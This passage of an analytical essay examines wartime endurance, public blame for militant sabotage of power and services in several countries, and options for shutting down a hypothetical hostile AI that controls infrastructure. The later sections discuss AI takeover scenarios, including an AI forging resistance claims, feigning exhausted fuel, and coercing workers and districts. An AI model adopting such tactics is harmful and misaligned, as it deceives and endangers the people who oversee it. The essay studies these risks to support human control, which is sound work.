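Millions of Ukrainians have left the country, and KIIS does not interview those who went abroad after the invasion or people under Russian occupation. Its sample therefore leaves out some of the people least able to bear deprivation. A phone poll also has trouble reaching anyone whose battery is dead or network is down, so it probably misses people on the days they suffer most. KIIS warns that wartime conditions add errors beyond its stated margin. Patriotic respondents may be more willing to talk to an interviewer, and others may give the answer they think is expected.

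Polls that ask different questions can seem to conflict. In July 2025, about a month after 60 percent told KIIS they would endure as long as necessary, Gallup found that 69 percent wanted negotiations to end the war as soon as possible. Many people evidently held both views. According to an analysis from the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, the polls show that Ukrainians increasingly want the war to end, though not on Russia's terms.

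Poll answers about hardship are also hard to interpret. RBC-Ukraine's *Готових терпіти війну стільки, скільки потрібно, стало менше* reports that 9 percent of respondents in the latest KIIS poll said their situation was no longer bearable, and 32 percent said life was hard but bearable. In 2020, before the full-scale invasion, 34 percent told another institute that their situation was unbearable. Life has hardly become easier since then, but people have probably changed what they compare themselves with, and many of the worst off have left.

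People can also support a war without taking part in it. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said around 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and the authorities were looking for two million people who had avoided the draft. That month, nearly two-thirds of Ukrainians polled by KIIS said they would endure as long as necessary.

### Will, physical ability and organisation

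Polls measure only people's will to go on. A population can also lose the physical ability to go on, because people without food, insulin or heat die or become too weak to work. Even willing, healthy people achieve little without organisation, which means leaders, communication, supplies and discipline.

How much deprivation a population can bear depends on its will, its physical strength and the state's ability to organise, but writers often treat a failure of any of these as a loss of will. Germans had lost much of their will in 1944, but the state still organised work and fighting, and enough people had the strength to do it. In Leningrad, hundreds of thousands of people reached their physical limit while the rationing system kept going. In February 1917, bad organisation had exhausted people's will in the same city, then called Petrograd, well before Russia ran out of food. Bread ran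 short because the overloaded railways could not bring in enough grain, and protests over bread grew into a revolution when the garrison's soldiers joined them.

North Vietnam, the usual example of exceptional will, also had the other two. The Soviet Union and China supplied it with food and weapons. Konrad Kellen, whom Mueller cites, interviewed captured soldiers and traced their morale partly to a shared belief that they could not lose, but also to regular self-criticism sessions that their officers used to reduce the fear of death. Mack likewise attributed insurgents' willingness to absorb losses to their leaders' intensive political work. Such work needs meetings, messengers and trusted local officials.

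A resistance that cut power and communications would damage its own organisation and its supporters' physical ability to endure the blackout long before anyone could measure their willingness to endure it. People might agree overwhelmingly that the blackout was worthwhile and still be unable to get diesel to a dialysis clinic. If the only working networks belonged to the AI, the resistance might not learn that its supporters had changed their minds.

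### When one's own side does the harm

An enemy's attacks can make people more willing to suffer. In Kyiv, the share of people ready to endure as long as necessary rose from 61 percent to 69 percent during a campaign of ballistic missile strikes in 2026. Grushetskyi thinks the strikes strengthened people's view of Russia as a threat to their existence. Kellen found that hatred of the United States helped sustain North Vietnamese soldiers, and Mack argued that a common enemy can unite groups that would otherwise quarrel.

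If people's own side carried out the sabotage, some of that anger would turn on the saboteurs. Neighbours would have caused the blackout, even if they did it because of the hostile AI, and militants who cut people's power have often faced public anger. People would also know that someone on their own side could stop the harm, so each extra week would look like a choice. Parents whose child died because a clinic had no electricity could reasonably ask who had agreed to the blackout.

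Hardship imposed by an enemy and hardship imposed by one's own side differ in degree. Ukrainians could have stopped many of the attacks on their grid by accepting Russia's terms, so to some extent they chose to go on suffering. Villagers near Kyiv largely forgave their own army for flooding their homes, although they could see that the city had survived. A resistance that explained its aims, warned people in advance and shared the losses fairly might keep more support than a government that sent other people's sons to die. If the AI was killing people openly, the killings would also provoke much of the anger the resistance needed.

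Surrender would probably not have saved the people of Leningrad, so they had little to gain by turning on their defenders. But an AI that wanted to divide people could offer to restore heat and water to any district that handed over its saboteurs, and cold, hungry people would have a strong reason to accept.

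## Sabotage campaigns: whom people blame when militants cut their services

Armed movements have often cut off power, transport or phones that their own supporters needed. The fullest surveys come from El Salvador, where very few people approved of the guerrillas after years of blackouts. Many Berliners were angry at the arsonists who cut their power in 2026. But people have usually blamed the authorities too, and hardly any research separates anger about lost services from anger about the killings that went with them.

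### Two blackouts in Berlin

An arson attack early on 9 September 2025 cut power to part of south-east Berlin. About 50,000 customers lost electricity, an official told the city parliament's interior committee (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Inhaltsprotokoll InnSichO 19/57*, 2025). LaPresse's *Germany blackout in Berlin investigations focus on political extremism* (2025) gives 43,000 households and 3,000 businesses, and reports that two nursing homes had to evacuate and several patients went to hospital. The Berliner's *50,000 households without power due to fire, police suspect arson* reports that emergency phone numbers also failed in the area. The outage lasted around 60 hours, according to the grid operator's notice (Stromnetz Berlin, *5. Update / End of power outage in Berlin-Johannisthal*, 2025). It was then the city's longest since the Second World War, but a longer one followed within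 four months.

The second attack came on 3 January 2026, in snow and frost, and hit the wealthier south-west. Frymark's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* reports that about 45,000 households, or 100,000 people, lost power, along with over 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes. Two-thirds of the households still had no power two days later, according to DW's *Berlin blackout* (2026), and crews finished a temporary repair only on 7 January.

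Hospitals ran on generators until their power returned, and some schools stayed closed after the holidays, according to ARY News' *30,000 households without power after grid attack paralyses SW Berlin*. Transformer Magazine reports that lifts stopped in tall buildings and mobile networks failed. Parker's *Berlin power outage highlights German vulnerability to sabotage* describes a family cooking on a camping stove and a man who slept in a woolly hat. The city paid for hotel rooms, and around 40 soldiers joined the relief effort.

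Nobody appears to have published an estimate of excess deaths. At the rates measured in earlier blackouts, an outage of this size and length would cause perhaps two to seven deaths. That is too few to stand out in a city where about 700 people die in an ordinary week. The cold and the number of care homes could have raised the toll, and the relief effort could have lowered it.

A far-left group calling itself Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed the January attack, and the authorities accepted the claim as genuine. *Thousands of Berliners lost power for days after climate activists struck*, by Tanno, Shukla and Kappeler, reports that the group cited the role of fossil fuels and AI in speeding up the climate crisis. The group said its main target was the fossil fuel industry. It apologised to poorer residents but expressed little sympathy for the owners of villas. An anonymous statement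 about the September attack had named a nearby technology park as the target and called the power cuts to homes acceptable collateral damage.

Residents saw no benefit from either attack. People lost their heating, but any AI systems the group objected to probably ran in data centres elsewhere and were not weakened.

The city's mayor, Kai Wegner, called the January attack "terrorism" (Jones, 2026, *Germany*), and federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation (DW, 2026). *Berlin blackout sparks anger after far-left arson attack on power grid* (Newswav) describes angry residents and quotes Roderich Kiesewetter, a conservative member of parliament, who suspected Moscow because the group's statement read better when translated into Russian. This is weak evidence of Russian involvement, but it shows how easily people can doubt who wrote an anonymous claim.

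Some of the anger soon turned on Wegner, who had played tennis on the first day of the blackout. On the far left, people who said they had used the Volcano name in 2011 posted a statement distancing themselves from the recent attacks, though nobody could confirm who they were. All of this is anecdotal, as reporters spoke to residents in warming centres and town halls, and no published poll seems to have asked those affected how they divided the blame between the arsonists and the city.

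### El Salvador's blackouts

The Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), an alliance of left-wing guerrillas, fought El Salvador's US-backed government from 1980 until a peace agreement in January 1992. It said it fought for the poor, but it attacked the economy they depended on. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported more than 3,500 attacks on the power grid in six years. *El Salvador* (INS Resource Information Center, 2000), a briefing for American immigration officials, cites estimates that economic sabotage had cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion or more by 1990. The eastern half of the country was often without power, and by mid-1987 the guerrillas had destroyed or badly damaged 83 of the 92 major bridges.

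The guerrillas often timed blackouts to make a political point. They cut power to the capital and half the country to protest government austerity, which closed banks, businesses, and television and radio stations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World*. They also blacked out half the country on the day of the March 1984 presidential election. Many polling stations had no ballots, The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported. The FMLN also banned road traffic six times in the first nine months of 1987, according to army figures cited in a human rights envoy's report to the United Nations (1988). The report said that deaths and injuries sometimes followed the bans. In December 1987, the FMLN attacked agricultural businesses under the slogan "We all eat or nobody eats".

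IUDOP, an institute at the Jesuit university in San Salvador, began polling people about the war in 1986. Its founder, the psychologist and priest Ignacio Martín-Baró, wanted to find out what Salvadorans thought at a time when the government and the newspapers claimed to speak for them. The results below come from two works by Martín-Baró, *Opinión pre-electoral y sentido del voto en El Salvador* and *Los medios de comunicación masiva y la opinión pública en El Salvador*, and two by IUDOP, *Opinión del pueblo salvadoreño sobre la paz en El Salvador* and *Los salvadoreños ante el año 1990*.

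| When | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| March 1988 | The country's two main problems | Economic crisis 66%, war and violence 43%, guerrillas and communism 3% |
| July–August 1988 | Who violates human rights most? | FMLN 22.5%, both sides 17.7%, army 10.8%, don't know 22.2% |
| December 1988 | How has the FMLN acted? | Well 2.5%, badly 59.3% |
| December 1988 | How has the army acted? | Well 45.1%, badly 10.2% |
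| May 1989 | How should the next government end the war? | Negotiate 75.2%, keep fighting 13.1% |
| Early 1991 | Do most people fear voicing political opinions? | Yes 74% |

The December 1988 survey result looks very bad for the guerrillas, but the survey didn't ask about electricity. Martín-Baró thought the guerrillas' image had worsened most among people who suffered the war indirectly, or who could see their own problems as the result of guerrilla attacks. People affected by blackouts fit that description well, but he also attributed the decline to government propaganda and to what he called openly terrorist acts by the FMLN.

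He also warned that praising the guerrillas or criticising the army to a stranger at the door was risky. Soldiers murdered him at the university in November 1989, and colleagues presented his paper at a conference the following month. In the 1988 human rights survey, 19 percent of those approached refused to answer, more than usual, and poorer people often said they were afraid to give political views. The true share who approved of the FMLN was surely above 2.5 percent. In 1994, when it could run as a legal party, it won about a fifth of the votes for the legislature, though by then it had stopped fighting and the blackouts were over.

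The four eastern departments lost power most often, but surveys there showed little sign that sabotage had directly turned people against the guerrillas. In the summer of 1988, about 4 percent of people in these departments named guerrillas or communism among the country's main problems, compared with 3.6 percent nationwide. The eastern sample was only about 360 people, and the guerrillas may also have had more supporters there, which could have hidden a backlash.

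People also blamed the government. In March 1988, when two-thirds of people named the economic crisis as a main problem, voters deserted the ruling Christian Democrats in what Martín-Baró called a punishment vote. Sabotage had made that crisis worse, so it may have helped make the government less popular, as the guerrillas hoped. But the winner was ARENA, a right-wing party whose founder had links to death squads, so the FMLN got a more hostile opponent.

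### A drought and a convenient culprit

In August 1991 El Salvador was cutting off electricity every night from ten until five because a severe drought had emptied its reservoirs. The FMLN then publicly called for more sabotage against "the economic interests of the powerful". Two days later the head of the state power company told reporters that new guerrilla attacks had made further rationing necessary. The American embassy cable *GOES Official Charges Electric Rationing Due to FMLN Sabotage* (U.S. Department of State, 1991) accepted that sabotage had made the shortage worse but named drought as the main cause. It said the guerrillas had "played right into the hands" of the government, which could now shift attention from the drought to the guerrillas.

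Ordinary customers could hardly have worked out how much each cause contributed. Officials had also blamed poor rains for rationing a few years earlier, although more rain fell in 1986 than in 1980, when the company rationed nothing. The company's finances were poor, partly because it had to keep paying for sabotage damage. A movement that announces attacks on the grid makes itself a plausible suspect for every later failure, including those caused by drought or bad management.

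By then the FMLN was using restraint to bargain. In September 1989 it offered to stop attacking telephones and electricity to bring the government to talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Salvador Rebels Offer to Suspend Sabotage in Bid for Talks*. In November 1991 it stopped all economic sabotage while the two sides finished a peace agreement. A member of the government's delegation said that sabotage of electricity and coffee plants was hurting the rebels politically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Salvadoran Rebels Call Cease-Fire in Civil War* (1991), though he had an obvious interest in saying so. But the offers also suggest that sabotage had given the rebels something to trade, a benefit that the opinion polls don't measure.

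### Lima under Shining Path

Shining Path, a Maoist group that began its war on the Peruvian state in 1980, repeatedly blacked out Lima, the capital. *Guerrilla uprising turns Peru into bloody battleground*, a 1987 newspaper report, describes two blackouts there within a week, one of which cut power over more than 1,000 kilometres. Later the group enforced "armed strikes", during which bus drivers and shopkeepers who worked risked being killed.

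The main evidence on blame comes from what Peruvians thought of their government's response to Shining Path. In April 1992, after more than a decade of violence and economic crisis, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress and ruled with the army's support. About 80 percent of Peruvians approved. His popularity began to slip when Shining Path bombed Lima heavily that summer, but it recovered after police captured the group's leader, Abimael Guzmán, in September. Voters re-elected Fujimori by a wide margin in 1995. People seem to have held the government responsible for stopping the violence and credited it when it did.

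None of this evidence separates anger at the blackouts from anger at Shining Path's killings, and the blackouts were probably a minor grievance by comparison. The group killed mayors, union leaders and villagers, and Peru's truth commission later held it responsible for 54 percent of the deaths reported to the commission. In February 1992 its members murdered María Elena Moyano, who had organised food programmes in one of Lima's poorest districts, and thousands of people came to her funeral.

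### South Africa, where most black homes had no electricity to lose

Umkhonto we Sizwe, the armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC), began its campaign in December 1961 with attacks on government buildings and electricity supplies. At his trial in 1964, Nelson Mandela said its founders had chosen sabotage over other kinds of violence because it did not have to kill anyone and would leave less bitterness between the races. Members had orders to avoid injuring people.

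The ANC remained popular and won nearly 63 percent of the vote in 1994, but this is weak evidence that people forgive careful saboteurs. Even in the early 1990s, only about a third of South African households had electricity, and most of those without it were black, so the campaign hurt industry and white households far more than the people the ANC fought for. The apartheid government was also so unjust to most of the population that almost any opponent could expect some sympathy. The ANC didn't always keep to its own rule, and a car bomb outside an air force headquarters in Pretoria killed 19 people in 1983.

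An attack on a hostile AI would come close to this only if a selective shutdown were possible.

### Iraq and Myanmar

Before the American-led invasion of 2003, Saddam Hussein's government favoured Baghdad, which had power for most of the day. By early 2007 residents often got only a few hours a day. Insurgents had repeatedly attacked the grid, but looting, lack of fuel, corruption and a surge in demand for imported air conditioners also contributed, and some provinces refused to share the power they generated. In a national poll for ABC News and other broadcasters that March, nearly nine in ten Iraqis called their electricity supply bad. More of them blamed American forces than al-Qaeda most for the country's violence, but the pollsters didn't ask whom they blamed for the blackouts.

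In June 2010 crowds in Basra protested against the power cuts, and Iraq's electricity minister resigned. Another minister resigned in the summer of 2021, when militants, including Islamic State, were attacking the grid during a heatwave. By then the government had had 18 years and tens of billions of dollars to fix the supply, so people blamed it for outages even when someone else had just cut the power.

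Both sides in Myanmar have deprived people of services since the army seized power in February 2021. The junta shut down mobile internet across the country and later cut communications to whole townships where the resistance was strong. Resistance fighters attacked the network of a phone company that the military partly owned, and damaged power supplies in several regions. Many households refused to pay their electricity bills to deny the junta money, and officials disconnected some of them. By 2024 even Yangon, the largest city, had electricity for only part of the day, although fuel shortages and the departure of foreign investors were probably bigger causes than sabotage.

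Evidence on whom people in Myanmar blame for lost services is almost entirely anecdotal. Pollsters cannot safely ask, and people who criticise either side may face arrest or worse. State media call the saboteurs terrorists, while exiled news outlets, which mostly sympathise with the resistance, quote residents who blame the junta. Many people hated the army before the first blackout, so they may be giving the resistance the benefit of the doubt, but nobody knows how long that would last.

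### Studies that try to isolate cause

Two studies come closer to measuring how people respond when a particular side hurts them, though both are about civilian deaths and injuries rather than lost services.

In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), the political scientists Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro compared Iraqi districts from week to week between 2004 and 2009. Insurgents carried out more attacks in a district after coalition forces killed civilians there, and fewer after they killed civilians themselves, perhaps because residents then gave the coalition more information about them. Attacks did not fall this way in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular. Condra and Shapiro inferred people's reactions from the number of attacks, so their study can't show directly what people thought.

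A year later Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai published a survey of 2,754 men in mostly Pashtun parts of Afghanistan. They measured support indirectly, by checking whether men liked a policy less when told that the Taliban or the NATO-led force backed it. Men who reported harm from the NATO-led force supported it less and the Taliban more. Harm from the Taliban did not increase support for the NATO-led force.

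Together, these findings suggest that people judge the same injury differently depending on who caused it, and that they are more lenient toward a movement they already see as their own. A foreign army is an obvious outsider, and a hostile AI might be too. But if the AI had run the hospitals well for ten years, many people might see the saboteurs as the outsiders.

### What moves the blame

Prior legitimacy seems to matter most, since it appears in both studies and fits the contrast between the ANC and the Volcano Group. The ANC had spent half a century building an organisation with members in the townships before it turned to sabotage. Few Berliners had heard of the Volcano Group, and nobody had chosen it to act for them.

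The effect of visible benefit is harder to test because so few campaigns produced any, but a blackout that stops people from doing something they care about is a poor way to win them over. The FMLN misread what people wanted when it tried to disrupt elections. In repeated IUDOP polls, over 75 percent of respondents said they intended to vote, even though many expected fraud. Martín-Baró concluded that the guerrillas' "useless violence" had made the elections look more legitimate.

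Advance warning can save lives, but it doesn't always win sympathy. The FMLN announced its traffic bans in advance, and bus drivers had reason to hear the announcements as threats. Railway strikers in Ireland did better by saying exactly whom they would refuse to carry. A warning is most likely to help when it includes an exemption or an end date, and the two Berlin attacks came with neither.

Short outages do less harm than long ones, but a series of them can still wear people out. Berlin's grid operator thanked residents for their patience in September. By January residents were in a second blackout, in colder weather, and politicians were asking why the city had not been better protected. No study has measured how quickly people stop forgiving repeated outages.

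Control of the news affects all of these. Wealthy families owned most of El Salvador's press, and the FMLN's two clandestine radio stations were hard to hear in the capital. The FMLN's blackouts also took independent broadcasters off the air. Even so, only about 5 percent of people accepted the official line that communism had caused the war, and Martín-Baró thought that people's experiences had shaped their views more than anything they heard. Experience is a less reliable guide to the cause of a blackout, because a dark flat looks the same whether guerrillas, a drought or the government caused it. An AI that ran the networks could cut off a district itself, publish a convincing claim of responsibility in the resistance's name, and then restore the power.

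### If people expected to die anyway

Defenders of sabotage can object that these cases are weak evidence of how people would react in a war for survival. Berliners faced no immediate threat from fossil fuels or AI as serious as a freezing flat, and most Salvadorans could expect to live longer if the fighting stopped. People who believed a hostile AI meant to kill them would compare the blackout with their own deaths. They might forgive, or even demand, losses that would have outraged them in peacetime.

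People sometimes support a fight against an enemy even when it brings them severe hardship. Allied bombing killed more than 50,000 French civilians in the Second World War. Much of it was aimed at railways and ports in places the Allies meant to free, but crowds still welcomed the troops in 1944. Many people in bombed Norman towns were bitter, though they could also see the occupation end within weeks. The Ukrainians who kept supporting the war through freezing winters saw Russia as a threat to their existence.

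El Salvador is a harder case for the objection. The United Nations truth commission of 1993 found that people blamed state forces and their allies for about 85 percent of the abuses reported to it, and the FMLN guerrillas for about 5 percent. Yet in 1988 twice as many people told the pollster IUDOP that the guerrillas were the worst violators of human rights as said the army was. Fear and timing partly explain this, since the army had done most of its killing in the early 1980s. Still, being in danger from the army did not lead people to say openly that they supported the guerrillas, and a resistance needs open help as well as private sympathy.

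People would also have to recognise the danger, and they might disagree about it for a long time. A resistance that struck before the AI had killed many people would face a public much like Berlin's. If it waited until nobody could doubt the threat, it would probably find more support, but by then the AI might have left it unable to act.

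## Exercises and analyses of an AI that controls infrastructure

A government that waited for proof that an AI was hostile would have little time to choose a response, and very few researchers have studied its options. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published two studies in the autumn of 2025. One assesses three extreme measures against an AI that has spread around the world, and the other describes how officials and analysts handled a similar crisis in an exercise. Neither estimates how many people the countermeasures would kill.

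### A test for last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice, with worldwide effect. It assumes a near-worst case, in which the AI has spread across the world's computers or soon will, threatens people on a large scale, and can keep running without human maintainers.

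The most destructive measure is a deliberate electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer argues that it would make sense only if people were sure it would do more harm to the AI's aims than to their own ability to survive and respond to whatever the AI did next. The same test can apply to a blackout or a railway strike. A low death toll would not be enough to pass it, because sabotage that killed few people could still leave the survivors without the phones, computers and electricity they needed to finish the fight.

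Vermeer doubts that an electromagnetic pulse would be worth the harm to people. Nobody can know in advance how much of the AI's equipment it would damage, but it could cripple the electricity supply that people depend on. If the AI restored itself from backups, or kept control of robots that the pulse had not damaged, people would have harmed themselves for very little gain. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the pulse for the start of a nuclear attack.

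Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but Vermeer expects that the shutdown would be incomplete and that a capable AI might find ways around it. At best it would contain the AI. People would still have to remove the AI from every machine it had reached, and organise that work without the internet. Payments, public safety and many industrial controls would suffer in the meantime.

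The third measure is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the hostile AI or compete with it for computing power. This would spare the infrastructure, and Vermeer thinks it is more likely to work than the other measures. But the idea is still speculative, and a program strong enough to defeat the hostile AI might also escape control.

These verdicts apply to an AI that is already almost everywhere. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, because they are not worldwide, but notes that they would probably be better wherever people could identify specific targets. Vermeer also assumes that the AI needs no human maintainers, which makes the outlook bleaker because such an AI could outlast almost anything people did. The study does not include estimates of either side's losses, so a government could not use it to work out whether a particular measure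 passes the test.

### What the players in RAND's exercise wanted to know

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025. Players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the American president in a security crisis. They first learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, that 26 people had died in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

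Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. All 11 players in the last run were officials, but only one of the 12 in the third run was.

In every run, the players doubted that the government could carry out a general shutdown. They wanted to know which systems it could shut down individually, starting with the riskiest. To find out, the government would need to know what equipment was in use and get help from the companies that made and ran it, some of which were foreign. The players also had no list of the infrastructure to protect first, so they used the official list of critical sectors, which covers much of the economy.

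The people playing the president's advisers also asked how much harm their own emergency measures would do to society, and nobody could give them an estimate. They assumed that the AI might have damaged some infrastructure beyond easy recovery, and they wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care.

Players in two of the runs disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought the danger might justify asking civilians to destroy threatening machines as a form of civil defence. Others objected that people would wreck systems everyone needed to get through the crisis. A government would find it hard to give civilians safe instructions either way if it did not know which systems it could do without.

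RAND designed the two-hour game to learn what players would ask for. It cannot show whether a shutdown would work or how many people it would kill. The organisers chose players who knew about AI or national security. Smith and colleagues mention no players who ran a grid, a waterworks or a hospital, and who might have had some of the answers. Still, players in all four runs, both officials and junior analysts, asked for a targeted shutdown.

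### Why people might refuse to unplug it

The AI in the exercise had broken into systems that people ran. An AI that people had relied on for years could be harder to turn off, even if it never resisted. Any system can become "too big to fail" once enough other services depend on it. Governments rescue some banks, for example, because their collapse would ruin businesses and savers who had done nothing wrong.

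When people depend on an AI, shutting it down does them more harm, so they need stronger evidence of danger before they will accept a shutdown. Everyone who would lose a livelihood, a treatment or a convenience also has a reason to object. Suppose a hospital's records, staff rotas and drug orders all went through one AI system, and experts put the chance that it would turn hostile at 1 percent. The hospital's patients could reasonably prefer to keep the system. People who had come to think of an AI as a friend might also prefer to keep it.

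If people waited until the danger was plain, the hospital might already have scrapped its old software and lost the staff who knew how to work without the AI. The shutdown would then kill more people than it would have a few years earlier.

### How long each side can last

Whether cutting a shared service can work depends on who runs out first. Let *T*ₐ be the number of days the AI can run on its own supplies, and *T*ₕ the number of days before people's losses pass what they will bear. (In Rosen's comparison of two sides at war, *T* was a total loss, but here it is a time.) Cutting the service helps only if

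*T*ₐ < *T*ₕ.

Suppose the AI's data centres have fuel for three days and people can hold out for seven, which is about when the German study of a two-week blackout expected a catastrophe. The AI stops first, and people have four days left. They will need that time, because the machines can start again when the power returns unless someone has disconnected them. If disconnecting them takes *d* days and restoring people's services takes *r* days, the full condition is

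*T*ₐ + *d* + *r* ≤ *T*ₕ.

Disconnecting the machines takes two days and restoring services takes one, which brings the total to six days. The resistance succeeds with a day to spare, so one serious delay could ruin the plan.

Suppose the AI has its own power plants and enough fuel for 180 days, while people can still last only seven. The AI would outlast them by almost six months, and the deaths in the blackout would not have stopped it. Even if people stored enough to last four times as long, they would last only 28 days.

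Apart from the German estimate, these numbers are invented, and a resistance would not know the real ones. If it wrongly believed the AI had three days of fuel, it would find out only by waiting while more people died, and each day it would be tempted to wait another. The AI could also pretend to have run out of fuel by going quiet.

### Repairs and partial cuts

If the AI can repair its own supply, its reserves only need to last until the repair is finished. An AI with three days of fuel that can restore its power in two days keeps running throughout the outage. A resistance that repeatedly cut the supply would also cut off every home that shared it, and the AI could refill its reserves between cuts while people grew weaker.

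In a partial cut, both sides last longer. Let *c* be the share of the normal supply that the AI loses, *m* the share of its normal use that it can manage with, and *B* its reserves, measured in days of full use. The AI draws on its reserves only to cover the shortfall, so

*T*ₐ = *B* / (*m* + *c* − 1).

If *m* + *c* is 1 or less, there is no shortfall and the AI can run indefinitely. For example, an AI that has three days of reserves and loses half its supply can last 30 days if it switches off 40 percent of its machines, and indefinitely if it switches off half.

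People can also ration electricity, as Ukraine has done through several winters with rotating power cuts, so a partial cut could raise *T*ₕ from days to months. The outcome then depends largely on who distributes the remaining electricity. *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that very large data centres take 10 percent or more of the electricity sold in at least four American states. Suppose a state where the share is exactly 10 percent loses half its supply. Everyone else would get 44 percent of their normal electricity if a hostile AI controlled distribution and served the data centres first, compared with 56 percent if people controlled it and gave the data centres none. However, if people could switch off the data centres directly, they would not need to cut the general supply at all.

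### Data centres with their own power plants

Developers are already making data centres less dependent on the grid, for commercial reasons. A new data centre may wait years for a connection, so many developers plan to build gas-fired power plants on site. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a report from the data firm Cleanview, Thomas estimates that an AI data centre can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt of capacity. The revenue from starting early can therefore pay for costly, inefficient generators.

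Several counts show how fast plans for gas power at data centers are growing. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports worldwide figures that the research firm BloombergNEF published in March. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports the firm's larger total from November. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) has the latest figures from Cleanview, which counts only American projects.

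| Count | Area | Operating | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March 2026, from Bloomberg Government | World | 2 GW | About 114 GW |
| Cleanview, mid-2026, from Thomas | United States | About 2 GW | About 90 GW |
| Cleanview, October 2026, from Newsroom America | United States | 4.9 GW | Over 115 GW |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026, from EconoTimes | World | Not given | 181 GW, of which 165 GW in the United States |

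By October, developers also had 15.8 GW under construction. In mid-year, Thomas expected only about 3 GW to be operating by the end of December, so plants are starting up faster than forecast. Some of the increase may come from better counting, since Cleanview rebuilt its tracker in the autumn. Thomas (2026) reports in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, a smaller rise than the two Cleanview totals in the table suggest.

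Developers may never build most of the projects they have announced. The International Energy Agency, which checks projects by satellite, found that many were still at an early stage, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) counts 47 GW of planned American projects, and the agency estimates that 15 to 27 GW could be supplying data centres worldwide, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. On-site gas plants also struggle to follow the quick swings in AI data centres' demand without batteries. The energy data company Enverus expects on-site plants to serve about 36 percent of the data centre capacity added in the United States from 2026 to 2030, as Haubert (2026) reports in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*, which would leave nearly two-thirds of the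 new capacity relying on the grid.

A site with its own power plant also does not necessarily have months of fuel. Most of these plants burn gas that comes from elsewhere, and about 60 percent of American households use gas for heating and cooking, according to Newsroom America. Cutting off the gas would therefore leave many homes cold, as cutting off the grid would.

Many developers plan to use their gas plants only until they get a grid connection. But BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that it may be profitable to keep the plants running afterwards. A data centre with both sources could keep working if it lost either one. So as developers build more of these plants, a general blackout would do less harm to the machines but the same harm to people.

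The same plants could make a selective shutdown easier. If people still controlled the switch, they could turn off a data centre that had its own power supply without cutting power to any homes. If a plant was also connected to the grid, they might be able to send its electricity to households. The 4.9 GW now operating would meet the average demand of roughly four million American homes.

Governments may also make AI harder to stop for strategic reasons. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict with rival states. That resilience would also protect an AI that later turned hostile.

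### Whether the AI still needs people

If an AI needed human workers, it would have a reason to keep them alive, and they could withhold their labor. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires companies in many countries, whose engineers learned much of what they know on the job.

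A refusal to make chips would work slowly. Suppose each chip lasts six years, the AI has equal numbers of every age, and nobody replaces them. It would lose a sixth of its original chips each year, and half of them in three years. People could live without new AI chips, so they could keep up the refusal as long as someone provided food for the engineers. The refusal would still harm people, since hospitals and vehicles need chips too. Refusing to maintain the grid would hurt the AI sooner, but it would also hurt everyone else.

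The AI could supply only the technicians and drivers it needed, along with their families, and cut off districts that went on strike, much as the German occupiers stopped food shipments after the Dutch railway strike. The workers with the most power over the AI would then have the most to lose by using that power.

An AI with robots that could do all this work would have much less reason to keep people alive. AI Impacts replies that robots with capable hands would still lack particular skills. A cautious AI would first test whether it could make chips and maintain a grid by itself, and people would probably notice such tests more easily than deception. The AI might instead persuade or force the skilled workers to cooperate while it learned, but it would need to control a great many people in different countries.

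One commenter objected that this argument overstates the AI's difficulties because it doesn't consider how the AI might solve them. The commenter agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long, for which there is no good estimate. AI Impacts also concedes that its argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, since one without them might not care whether it survived.

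The AI that Vermeer describes no longer needs people. If an AI still needed them, workers could put pressure on it by refusing to build or repair its machines, without cutting off anyone's water. Once it could manage without them, they would lose that option, and sabotage would also be less likely to work because the AI could restore its own supplies.

### What preparation would change

A selective shutdown would change the race more than anything else, because people could wait for the AI to run out of power without losing their own services. Some of the rules needed for a selective shutdown already exist. In 2025 Texas passed a law that lets the grid operator disconnect users above 75 megawatts when the grid is under strain. Thomas suggests the law may also have encouraged developers to build their own power plants. In Canada, the utility Hydro-Québec can make cryptocurrency miners cut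 their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice. Google has agreed to reduce its data centres' use when some American grids are short of power.

These arrangements are meant to protect the grid and would not be enough against a hostile AI, because a disconnected data centre could switch to its own generators. The same building might also hold hospital records or process payments, so turning it off could harm patients and interrupt payments. Operators would have to list in advance which computing services people depend on, and move them somewhere that could stay on. The players in RAND's exercise would have found such a list useful.

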